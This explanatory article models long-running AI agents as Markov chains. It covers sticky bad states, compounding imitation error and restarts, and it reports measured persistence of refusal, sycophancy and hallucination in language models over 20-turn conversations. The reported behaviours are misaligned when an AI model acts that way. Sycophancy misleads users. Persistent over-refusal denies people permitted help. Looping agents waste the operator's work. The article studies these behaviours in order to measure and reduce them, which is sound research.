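# Estimating how autonomous AI agents behave over long runs

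## A running agent as a random process

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. At each step, the model reads a text describing its situation and chooses an action, such as running a piece of code or opening a web page. The result becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts such systems with the first chatbots, which responded to a prompt and then stopped. An agent can run for thousands of steps without anyone monitoring it.

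A tester can estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves in one answer by collecting many separate answers and counting the bad ones. Someone who leaves an agent running for a month would rather know what share of the month it will spend misbehaving, which also depends on how long it takes to recover. A model that goes wrong once in a hundred answers and recovers at once misbehaves for about 1 percent of the month. If it goes wrong just as seldom but then needs 25 steps on average to recover, it misbehaves for 20 percent of the month.

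Markov chain theory, a branch of probability, connects the two numbers. It treats a run as a random process that moves from state to state, and it gives conditions under which the share of time spent in each state settles down, and how quickly. Real agents meet those conditions only partly, and the results depend heavily on how an investigator chooses the states.

### States, transitions and shares of time

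A hypothetical agent has two states, working and stuck. While stuck, it keeps repeating an action that has already failed. At each step, a working agent has a 1 percent chance of becoming stuck, and a stuck agent has a 4 percent chance of getting back to work. Each of these is a transition probability, the chance of moving from one given state to another in one step. The 1 percent is also the entry rate of the stuck state, and the 4 percent is its exit rate.

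Strictly, a state is everything that determines the probabilities of the next step. If "working" and "stuck" are states in this sense, the process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. An agent that has been stuck for 300 steps then has the same 4 percent chance of escaping on the next step as one that has just become stuck.

If the agent starts in the working state, the probability that it is stuck is 1 percent after one step, 8.0 percent after ten, 18.5 percent after fifty and 19.9 percent after a hundred. The probability levels off at 20 percent because the chances of entering and leaving the stuck state on a given step are then equal, with 1 percent of 80 percent and 4 percent of 20 percent both coming to 0.8 percent. These shares, 80 percent working and 20 percent stuck, are the chain's stationary distribution, which means that once the chain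 reaches them, they no longer change from step to step. In any two-state chain, the stationary share of a state is its entry rate divided by the sum of its entry and exit rates.

If the agent is stuck with probability p now, the probability one step later is 0.96p + 0.01(1 − p), which equals 0.01 + 0.95p. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.95 × (p − 0.2), so every step shrinks the distance from 20 percent to 0.95 of its former size. That factor is the chain's second eigenvalue. Larger chains have more eigenvalues, of which the largest is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution. The next largest in absolute value sets how fast the influence of the starting state fades. An engine-replacement example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has a second eigenvalue of 0.5, so its starting state stops mattering within a handful of steps. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a study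 of how conversation history traps language models, explains that a second eigenvalue close to 1 points to a bottleneck. The chain seldom crosses from one region of states to another, so a run that begins on one side tends to stay there for a long time.

The mixing time expresses the same thing in steps. It is the number of steps it takes, from the worst possible start, for the chain's distribution to come within a chosen tolerance of the stationary one. The usual measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states, and a common tolerance is one quarter. In the example, the worst start is the stuck state, and the distance after t steps is 0.8 × 0.95^t, which drops below one quarter after 23 steps and below one hundredth after 86.

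Occupancy is the share of a run's steps spent in a given state over a stated number of steps, called the horizon. It describes a finite run, whereas the stationary distribution depends only on the transition probabilities. The invented agent, starting in the work state, spends an average of 16 percent of its first 100 steps stuck.

### When every run settles into the same shares

A finite chain has exactly one stationary distribution if it is irreducible, which means that it can get from every state to every other, perhaps in several steps. This is also true if the chain can leave some states for good but always ends up in the same closed group of states. For the probabilities to converge to that distribution from every start, the chain must also be aperiodic. A periodic chain can return to a state only after a number of steps that is a multiple of some fixed integer greater than one.

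*Limit behavior 2*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a two-state chain that switches states at every step. After any even number of steps the chain is back where it began, so its state probabilities never converge to the stationary distribution, which is half and half. The share of visits to each state, however, does converge to one half. The chapter's theorem on convergence of the probabilities requires a chain that is both irreducible and aperiodic, while its ergodic theorem, which concerns the long-run share of visits, requires only irreducibility. Estimating occupancy relies on the ergodic theorem, so periodicity does little harm. In the chapter's nine-state model of a robot vacuum cleaner, the visit shares from a single simulated path of 50,000 steps were within 0.003 of the stationary ones.

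Language models do produce such cycles. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence and fed each result back as the next input. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word, the chains typically ended in one fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A chain that starts from an unrelated sentence will generally end in a different cycle, in which case the long-run shares depend on the start. Geng and colleagues warn that their setting guarantees neither aperiodicity nor a single closed group of states.

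An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves, such as task completion or permanent shutdown. Suppose the operator of the invented agent shuts it down with a chance of 1 in 1,000 at each step. The stationary distribution then puts all the probability on "shut down", which is correct but doesn't describe how the agent behaves before shutdown, and that behavior is what matters. A run lasts 1,000 steps on average, and the agent is stuck for about 196 of them. If there are two absorbing states, such as success and failure, the stationary distribution is no longer unique, and an investigator has to work out what fraction of runs ends in each.

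### A language model as a finite Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model is exactly a Markov chain if the state is the whole text in front of the model. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes the probabilities of the next token from a limited number of preceding ones, its context window. Each new token joins the end of the sequence, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The current sequence therefore fixes the probabilities of the next sequence, even when the model uses details from far back in the window. Because the vocabulary and the window are finite, there are finitely many possible sequences.

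With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 sequences of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, or 14 states in all. The table of transition probabilities has 196 entries, but at most 28 are nonzero because each sequence has only two possible successors. The six shorter sequences occur only at the beginning of a run, after which the chain stays among the eight full windows. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model on a string of 40 zeros and ones, read off its complete transition table and computed the stationary distribution.

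They also proved that the stationary distribution is unique for every model of this kind. This holds because the network's last layer gives every token a probability above zero, so the chain can move from any full window to any other within one window's length of new tokens. Greedy decoding removes this guarantee, and so can sampling rules that cut off improbable tokens. The theorem doesn't cover a token that ends the text, which would act as an absorbing state.

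How fast the chain converges depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. The toy model reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. All three chains have a unique stationary distribution, but at temperature 0.2 the chain converges too slowly for anyone to observe it.

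A realistic model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens has 50,000 to the power 100,000 possible full windows, or about 10 to the power 470,000. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has a much smaller window, but Zekri and colleagues still estimate about 10 to the power 9,632 nonzero transition probabilities for it, compared with 500 billion tokens of training text.

At this size, their guarantee on the speed of convergence has no practical use. For a window of K tokens, the theorem bounds the distance from the stationary distribution after n steps by roughly (1 − 2ε)^(n/K), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. The probabilities of all destinations add up to one, so ε cannot exceed one divided by the number of full windows. The bound therefore guarantees convergence only after roughly 10^470,000 steps. The paper's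 convergence curves for real models assume an ε of one in a million, which is far too large for any realistic window. Real models may well settle much sooner in the respects that matter to an operator, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

### What tools, files and memory add to the state

An agent's state includes more than the text in its window. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a step consists of observing the environment, optionally retrieving something from memory, running the model, and acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probabilities of the next action as a function of the system prompt (the standing instructions), the retrieved memories and the recent history, and lets the agent save new entries after it acts. A note saved at step 200 can therefore re-enter the window at step 9,000, long after it left. If the state is defined as the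 window alone, the next step depends on the distant past as well as the current state, so the process is not Markov. Including the memory store in the state restores the Markov property.

The state should also include files and the outside world. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models an agent whose language model receives only a report in words of the physical situation. Two situations with the same report can develop differently, so the state should include the environment even where the model cannot read it. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as all the information the agent retains, which may include its objectives, summaries of its history, code, file systems and replies from other programs.

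This wider state changes some of the conclusions about bare language models. In the chain of Zekri and colleagues, the opening prompt eventually drops out of the window and its influence fades. If the agent software supplies the system prompt again at each step, the instructions stay in force and the long-run shares can depend on them. If an agent adds to a log and never deletes anything, no complete state occurs twice, so there is no stationary distribution over complete states. An environment that changes irreversibly raises the same difficulty, as the section on agents left running for days or weeks describes. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the possible action sequences of an agent with bounded memory form a regular language, the kind that a finite-state machine can recognise, so existing verification methods apply. If the agent can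 read and write unbounded memory, some questions about its behaviour become undecidable.

### Coarse labels

An agent that takes one step per second makes about 2.6 million steps in a month, far fewer than the 10 to the power 470,000 possible states. Every practical estimate therefore groups states under a few labels, such as "working", "stuck" or "refusing", and counts the moves between them. Koohestani and colleagues do this formally, with a function that maps each concrete situation to one of finitely many abstract states, and then ask how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe one.

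The grouped process may not be a Markov chain, even when the underlying one is. Suppose that "working" covers both agents with a clean memory file and agents whose file contains a wrong note from an earlier failure. The chance of getting stuck at each step is 1 in 1,000 with a clean file and 1 in 10 with the note. An agent that just got unstuck probably still has the note, so the label "working" omits information that helps predict the next step. The grouped process is still a Markov chain if all situations under one label have the same total probability of moving to each of the other labels, but that condition fails in this example.

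The error depends on what the investigator wants to estimate. Counting moves between the labels gives a single average entry rate, which is too low right after a failure and too high otherwise. If the counts come from a run long enough to have settled, this average still gives the right long-run share, because moves in and out must balance whatever causes them. If the counts come from short runs that all began with a clean file, the share will be too low. The estimated mixing time can be wrong in both cases.

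Song and colleagues defend the memoryless description on practical grounds, arguing that agents routinely run far past their context window and so have to condense their history and continue from the condensed version. This is a fair argument for treating everything the agent retains as the state, but it does not show that three or four labels are enough to describe that state.

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini produce a chain of 500 rephrasings from each starting sentence. These chains are Markov by construction, since each call to the model contains only the instruction and the last sentence. The researchers treated each sentence that recurred at least five times as a separate state (about ten per chain) and lumped all others into one. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the first half of each chain and used the resulting stationary distribution to predict the share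 of visits to each state in the second half. This was somewhat less accurate than using the first half's visit shares as the prediction. The median errors in total variation were 0.31 to 0.41 for the stationary distribution and 0.25 to 0.33 for the visit shares.

The estimated second eigenvalue averaged between 0.59 and 0.70, which would bring a chain close to its stationary shares within about a dozen steps. Yet between 66 and 76 percent of the chains were still producing sentences they had never produced before in the last fifty of the 500 steps, so the lumped chain appeared to settle much faster than the real one. Part of this gap probably comes from the estimation method, which adds half a count to every possible transition and so makes rarely visited states look better connected than they are. A later section covers tests of the Markov assumption on recorded runs, which are meant to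 catch such failures before anyone relies on the forecast.

### Runs that end before the chain mixes

The stationary distribution may be the wrong thing to report even when the transition probabilities are known exactly. If both of the invented agent's rates are divided by 100, it becomes stuck with probability 0.01 percent per step and recovers with probability 0.04 percent. The stationary share of the stuck state is still 20 percent, but the second eigenvalue rises from 0.95 to 0.9995, and the mixing time from 23 steps to about 2,300. The table gives the average occupancy of the stuck state for agents that start in the working state.

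| Horizon in steps | Rates of 1% and 4% | Rates of 0.01% and 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 16.0% |

If a two-state chain starts outside a given state, its average occupancy of that state over n steps is the stationary share multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ^n) / (n(1 − λ)), where λ is the chain's second eigenvalue. The correction is negligible when n is many times the mixing time. In a deployment of 1,000 steps with the slow rates, however, the stationary share would overstate the average occupancy almost fivefold.

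The average also hides how unevenly stuck time is spread across runs. About nine in ten of those slow runs of 1,000 steps never get stuck, while the remaining tenth spend an average of 45 percent of their steps stuck. The starting state matters just as much. An agent that is already stuck when the 1,000 steps begin will, on average, spend 83 percent of them stuck.

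## How a state that is rare in training can fill a long run

Suppose developers train an agent on 20-step tasks and a customer then runs it for tens of thousands of steps. The agent can spend about 1 percent of its steps in a bad state during training and about 91 percent during deployment, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. This happens when the agent is unlikely to enter the state at any given step but even less likely to leave it once there.

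### An agent with a sticky state

A hypothetical agent has a normal state and a sticky state, meaning a state with a very low exit rate. In the sticky state, the agent might be relying on a false statement it wrote in its own notes. At each step, a normal agent enters the sticky state with probability a = 0.001, and a sticky agent returns to normal with probability b = 0.0001. These rates are invented. The next section covers rates that researchers have measured in real models.

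By the formula in the previous section, the stationary share of the sticky state is a/(a + b), or 0.001/0.0011 = 91 percent. Each step multiplies the distance from that share by the second eigenvalue, which is 1 − a − b in any two-state chain and 0.9989 for this agent. An agent that starts in the normal state begins at a distance of a/(a + b), so the probability p(t) that it is in the sticky state after t steps is

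p(t) = [a/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t].

The average durations give the same long-run share. On average, the agent stays normal for 1/a = 1,000 steps and then sticky for 1/b = 10,000, so it spends 10,000 of every 11,000 steps in the sticky state.

| Steps since a normal start | Chance of being sticky at that step | Average occupancy up to then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
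| 1,000 | 61% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 83% |
| No limit | 91% | 91% |

### What short episodes reveal

When t is small, p(t) is close to a × t, which does not depend on the exit rate. A run that has just begun has had little time to enter the sticky state and almost none to leave it. The next table keeps the entry rate at 0.001 and varies only the exit rate.

| Exit rate | Average stay in steps | Average occupancy over 20 steps | Chance of being sticky at step 1,000 | Long-run share |
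|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never leaves | 0.94% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.94% | 61% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.89% | 9% | 9% |

A tester who measured occupancy over 20-step episodes could not tell the first three agents apart, although their long-run shares range from 50 to 100 percent. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the entry rate to the exit rate.

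Collecting more short episodes helps less than one might expect. In 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, the agent enters the sticky state about 200 times and spends about 1,900 steps there. The expected number of exits is 0.19, so there is an 83 percent chance of seeing none. A later section covers what it takes to estimate an exit rate directly.

Short training episodes also give the agent almost no practice at leaving the sticky state. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to reward, so it can teach an escape only if the agent sometimes escapes during training. Short episodes also penalise entering the state too little. An agent that enters it during a 20-step episode spends about ten steps there before the episode ends, compared with 10,000 in a long run, so a penalty proportional to the time spent there is about a thousand times too small. The agent may still learn to escape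 through other parts of its training, such as general practice at checking its own work, which would raise the exit rate.

### How errors in the rates affect the long-run share

Doubling the exit rate to 0.0002 lowers the sticky state's long-run share from 91 to 83 percent, and halving it raises the share to 95 percent. Raising the exit rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step, lowers the share to 50 percent. Adding the same 0.0009 to the entry rate instead would raise the share only to 95 percent.

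*A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) surveys and compares general bounds on such effects. Let P and R be the tables of transition probabilities for two aperiodic chains on the same finite set of states, each with a single closed group of states and hence a unique stationary distribution. Then each state's stationary share differs between the two chains by at most κ × ‖R − P‖. Here κ is a condition number that depends only on P, and ‖R − P‖ is the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of the table.

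In a two-state chain, κ is 1/(2(a + b)). It is 455 for the sticky agent and 10 for the agent in the previous section, which got stuck with probability 1 percent and recovered with probability 4 percent. Since a + b is also the gap between 1 and the second eigenvalue, a two-state chain in which the effect of the starting state fades slowly is also sensitive to errors in its rates. Doubling the sticky agent's exit rate changes two entries in one row of the transition matrix by 0.0001 each, so the bound on the shift is 9.1 percentage points, and the actual shift is 7.6.

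With more states, the sensitivity depends on how they connect. Abbas and colleagues calculate the condition number for a ring, where the chain moves only between neighbours, and for a star, where every route passes through a central state. The condition number grows in proportion to the number of states in the ring but is independent of that number in the star. An agent that returns to a common planning step after every subtask may therefore have a more predictable long-run distribution than one that moves only between neighbouring situations.

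A single condition number also does not show which transitions matter. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, measure how sensitive the relative error of the stationary shares is to each transition. For the transition from state i to state j, the sensitivity is one divided by the probability that a chain starting in i reaches j before returning to i. The sticky agent's exit rate has a sensitivity of 10,000, and its entry rate has a sensitivity of 1,000. In a larger chain, a very improbable transition may hardly matter if the chain has other routes between the same two states.

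Thiede and colleagues also discuss an older bound that needs no condition number. It applies to two irreducible chains with L states and zero transition probabilities in the same places. If all their probabilities of moving between different states agree to within a factor of c, their stationary shares agree to within a factor of c^L. When these probabilities are known to within a factor of two, the shares for two states are correct to within a factor of four. For ten states, the guaranteed factor is 1,024, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

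Neither of their approaches works if an essential rate might be zero. Thiede and colleagues point out that if the margins of error allow a chain that cannot get from every state to every other, nothing general can be said about the error in the stationary distribution. A tester whose 10,000 short episodes contained no exits has this problem. At 95 percent confidence, 1,900 sticky steps without an exit are consistent with any exit rate from zero to about 0.0016, so the sticky state could take up anywhere from 39 to 100 percent of a long run.

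### Compounding error in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning met a similar problem when they trained robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the learner uses recordings to learn to predict what the expert did in each situation. The recordings contain only situations the expert reached, so after a mistake the learner may reach a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

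Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations that the expert visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then the learner's expected loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most εT². For example, if the learner never recovers from its first mistake, a first mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is about ε, so the expected loss summed over all steps is about εT²/2.

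The sticky agent behaves almost exactly like this at first. It averages 0.19 steps in the sticky state over a 20-step run and 4.8 over a 100-step run, so a run five times as long contains 25 times as many sticky steps. Growth slows once most runs have entered the state, because the number of sticky steps cannot exceed T. When T is greater than 1/ε, the bound is larger than T and therefore rules nothing out.

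The quadratic growth does not require a permanent failure. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If the program makes an error with probability ε when it receives the correct previous item, the expected number of mistakes when it runs on its own output can be

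T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε).

This is also the expected number of sticky steps in a two-state chain whose entry and exit rates both equal ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the program makes one mistake on average when it receives correct inputs and 284 when it runs on its own output. As T grows, the error rate of a program running on its own output approaches one half, however small ε is.

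Some language models also err more after earlier errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up the number for a given word at each turn and adding it. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the history was fully correct, so context length also played a part. The inserted errors reduced accuracy in larger models too, but not in models that reason at length before answering, so an operator cannot assume that every agent has this tendency.

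### Training an agent to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and for each situation it reaches, the expert records the action the expert would have taken. The developers then retrain the learner on all the examples collected so far. Over several rounds, the training data come to include the situations that the learner's mistakes produce.

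The guarantee for a learner trained this way depends on how much loss one mistake adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that loss is at most u, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations it visits itself, the total extra loss is at most uεT. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 10, this bound is 10, compared with 1,000 for the quadratic bound. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small if the process mixes rapidly under the expert's control, so that a few steps of expert behaviour erase the effect of the mistake. If even the expert cannot undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows quadratically again.

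DAgger can therefore help the sticky agent if an expert would know how to leave the sticky state. The expert's labels then provide the missing examples of leaving, and training on them should raise the exit rate. An agent can recover in this sense from a false statement in a notes file, but not from deleting the only copy of a database.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth in error, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it during training. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) therefore relies on extra structure in the task or a different way of collecting data.

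Measuring error over whole runs gives a more favourable result. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues on standard next-token training. The theorem assumes that at least one model available to the learner matches the expert exactly. With enough complete demonstrations, the distribution of the learner's runs then comes close to the expert's, and the error bound does not depend on run length. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which starts from a per-step error rate. But the demonstrations must be as long as the runs the guarantee covers, so 20-step demonstrations provide no guarantee about step 1,000.

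The dependence on length returns if no model in the class matches the expert, for example when a small model learns from a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the learner's runs and the expert's can then exceed the best achievable value by a factor proportional to run length. Every training objective that sums a separate loss for each step has this weakness. Other estimators avoid it in principle but take too much computation to be practical.

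Recent experiments with programming agents support the basic picture, although their runs last only tens of steps. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared an expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with two smaller models trained to imitate it. At every turn, they converted each run's history into a list of numbers and measured the distance between the smaller models' histories and the expert's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly.

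They then let a student begin each training run and had the expert take over at a random turn. They kept the runs that solved the problem and trained the student only on the expert's turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a student trained on 961 such runs and 2,000 ordinary expert runs solved 40 percent, compared with 36 percent for one trained on 3,000 ordinary expert runs.

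It is less clear that the student learned to leave sticky states. Lauffer and colleagues had another model classify the failed runs, and its labels imply that about 12 percent of the original student's runs ended in a repetitive loop without a submitted solution. This fell to about 9 percent after ordinary imitation and 10 percent after training with expert takeovers. The takeovers therefore increased the number of solved problems without visibly reducing loops more than ordinary imitation did. They also found loops in runs that eventually passed all the tests. Leaving those runs in the training data lowered the larger student's score from 40 to 36.4 percent, so selecting runs by final success alone can reinforce a sticky state.

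Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, followed the original method more closely. They chose at random whether the student or the teacher acted at each turn, and reduced the teacher's share of the turns as training went on. The teacher supplied the training label at every turn, whoever acted. After this training, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run, compared with 22.9 percent after ordinary imitation. The researchers also measured how far the student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Under ordinary imitation, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Loops were a smaller share of the unsubmitted runs after DAgger, but each method left only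 about ten unsubmitted runs, too few to show a difference in exit rates.

### Vanishingly rare mistakes in game theory

In the early 1990s, economists proved similar results about social conventions. In a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, everyone does best by doing what the others do. Each convention sustains itself, so equilibrium theory alone does not predict which one a society will adopt. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random disturbances and asked where the process spends its time as the disturbances become vanishingly rare. States that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable.

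Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied the idea to a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random mutations can occur in every period. They found that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion for players who respond to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, the players typically follow one convention almost all the time.

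To identify which convention is selected, *The Evolution of Conventions* finds the path of least resistance from each convention to every other, where resistance is roughly the number of mistakes the path requires. The stochastically stable convention is the one that can be reached from the others with the least overall resistance. In games with two players and two strategies, this is essentially the risk-dominant convention, the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

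The sticky agent's rates fit this pattern. Suppose each mistake has probability ε, entering the sticky state takes three mistakes in one step, and leaving takes four. The entry rate is then ε³, the exit rate is ε⁴, and the sticky state's long-run share is 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these are the rates of 0.001 and 0.0001 used above, and the share is 91 percent. With ε = 0.01, the share rises to 99 percent, because making each mistake ten times rarer makes entries 1,000 times rarer and exits 10,000 times rarer.

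The more reliable agent, however, takes much longer to enter the sticky state for the first time, on average a million steps instead of 1,000. Over a deployment of 10,000 steps, the average occupancy falls from 83 percent to about 0.5 percent, so the more reliable agent is far better for any operator who stops it by then. The long-run result also depends on mistakes being equally likely in both states. If their probability in the sticky state were the square root of ε, the four mistakes needed to leave it would have probability ε², which exceeds the entry rate of ε³. The sticky state's long-run share would then approach zero as ε shrank.

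### Restarts

An operator can keep occupancy low without changing the model by restarting the agent before it has had much time to enter the sticky state. Suppose each restart clears the agent's context and files, returning it to the normal state. With a restart every 100 steps, average occupancy stays at 4.8 percent however long the deployment lasts. It is 36 percent with a restart every 1,000 steps and 83 percent with one every 10,000.

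A long-run share exists even though every run is short. Huang (2020) proved in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an endless series of finite episodes has exactly one stationary distribution under any fixed policy, provided that all episodes begin in the same way and their average length is finite. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the probability of being in the sticky state climbs to about 9 percent during each episode and drops to zero when the next begins, but the average over many episodes settles at 4.8 percent.

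The timing of restarts matters as well as their number. If a restart happens at random with probability 0.01 per step, the average gap is still 100 steps, but the long-run share of time in the sticky state is 8.9 percent. Some gaps are much longer than 100 steps, and those contain most of the sticky time. A monitor that catches a sticky agent with probability 0.1 per step and restarts it would cut the average stay to about ten steps and the long-run share to 1 percent.

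Restarts also discard useful work, so an operator may let each new run read the previous run's notes. If the false statement is in those notes, the new run begins in the sticky state. With restarts every 100 steps, average occupancy rises to 13 percent if the sticky state survives half the restarts and to 46 percent if it survives nine in ten. If it survives all of them, the restarts have no effect and average occupancy returns to 91 percent. Huang's result does not apply to the episodes individually, because they no longer all begin the same way. A later section describes trading agents that inherited a record of another agent's drifted behaviour.

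### When the sticky state stays rare

A bad state that is rare in training often stays rare in deployment. With the same entry rate (a = 0.001) and an exit rate of b = 0.04, the agent spends only 2.4 percent of a long run in the bad state. The share also stays small in a short deployment, whatever the exit rate. If an agent starts in the normal state and runs for T steps, the expected share of steps it spends in the bad state is at most aT/2, and also at most a/b however long the run. A tester can establish the first limit from short episodes alone, provided that the entry rate is the same in deployment. The second limit requires evidence about how the agent leaves the state, and 20-step episodes contain almost none.

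## Refusal, sycophancy and error over twenty-turn conversations

The entry and exit rates in the examples so far were invented. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues estimated such rates for real language models by fitting two-state chains to conversations of 20 turns. They found that after a model refuses a request, tells a user what the user wants to hear or gives a wrong answer, it tends to do the same on the next turn. The tendency is strongest for refusal, but even there the effect of the starting state on the fitted chain mostly disappears within about nine turns.

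### Twenty similar questions in a row

Simhi and colleagues studied three open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on six sets of prompts. SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer contain requests that a cautious model may refuse. TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain factual questions, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The other two test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In S-neg, the user claims expertise and proposes a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. In S-pos, the user proposes the right answer but admits to usually being wrong, and a sycophantic model fails to confirm it.

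For each model on each question set, the researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, where a turn is one question and one answer. They ordered the questions by starting from a random one and repeatedly moving to the most similar unused question. Each conversation used consecutive questions from this list and opened with a sample exchange, which showed a refusal in the refusal sets and a correct answer in the others. A program labelled the models' answers by searching for the reference answer or for phrases such as "I can't". When the researchers checked 900 labels by hand, about 6.5 percent were wrong.

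The models used greedy decoding, so the same conversation should always lead to the same next answer. All the randomness in the fitted chain therefore comes from the choice of questions. A 90 percent chance of refusing again means that the model refused 90 percent of the questions that followed a refusal.

### From staying probabilities to long-run shares

The researchers summarised each table of transition probabilities by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. These entries are the probabilities of continuing the behaviour and of continuing without it. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, one of which is always 1 for a transition matrix, so in a two-state chain the trace is 1 plus the second eigenvalue. If the last answer made no difference, a model would show the behaviour with the same probability p after either kind of answer. The diagonal entries would then be p and 1 −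 p, making the trace 1 and the second eigenvalue zero.

The table gives averages over the three models. The last two columns are calculated from these averages, and the final one gives the number of turns after which the starting state changes the probability of the behaviour by less than one percentage point.

| Question set | Behaviour | Continues | Stays absent | Trace | Long-run share | Turns to forget the start |
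|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 77% | 9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 73% | 9 |
| S-pos | Sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 34% | 5 |
| S-neg | Sycophancy | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 13% | 3 |
| Natural Questions | Hallucination | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 70% | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Hallucination | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 36% | 3 |

The mean trace is 1.31. Two closed models from 2025 gave broadly similar results. On the factual sets, GPT-5 had traces of 1.14 and 1.02, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.10 and 1.04. On the sycophancy sets, GPT-5 had 1.23 and 1.05, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.40 and 0.99. The researchers did not test the closed models on refusal because the companies filter requests before they reach the model.

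On SORRY-Bench, a refusal is followed by another refusal 90 percent of the time, and a compliant answer by another compliant answer 67 percent of the time. Refusal therefore has an entry rate of 0.33 and an exit rate of 0.10, which gives it a long-run share of 0.33/0.43, or 77 percent. The chance of a refusal on the next turn is 57 percentage points higher after a refusal than after a compliant answer. Each further turn multiplies this gap by the second eigenvalue, 0.57, so it shrinks to 32 points after two turns, 6 after five and 0.6 after nine. With the usual tolerance of one quarter, the mixing time is two turns.

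Wrong labels can make persistence look weaker than it is. If 6.5 percent of the refusal labels were wrong at random, a true second eigenvalue of about 0.86 would appear as 0.57, and the effect of the chain's starting state would take about 32 turns to fade. The errors probably aren't random, since they depend on how a model words its answers, so this only roughly indicates how far off the estimate might be.

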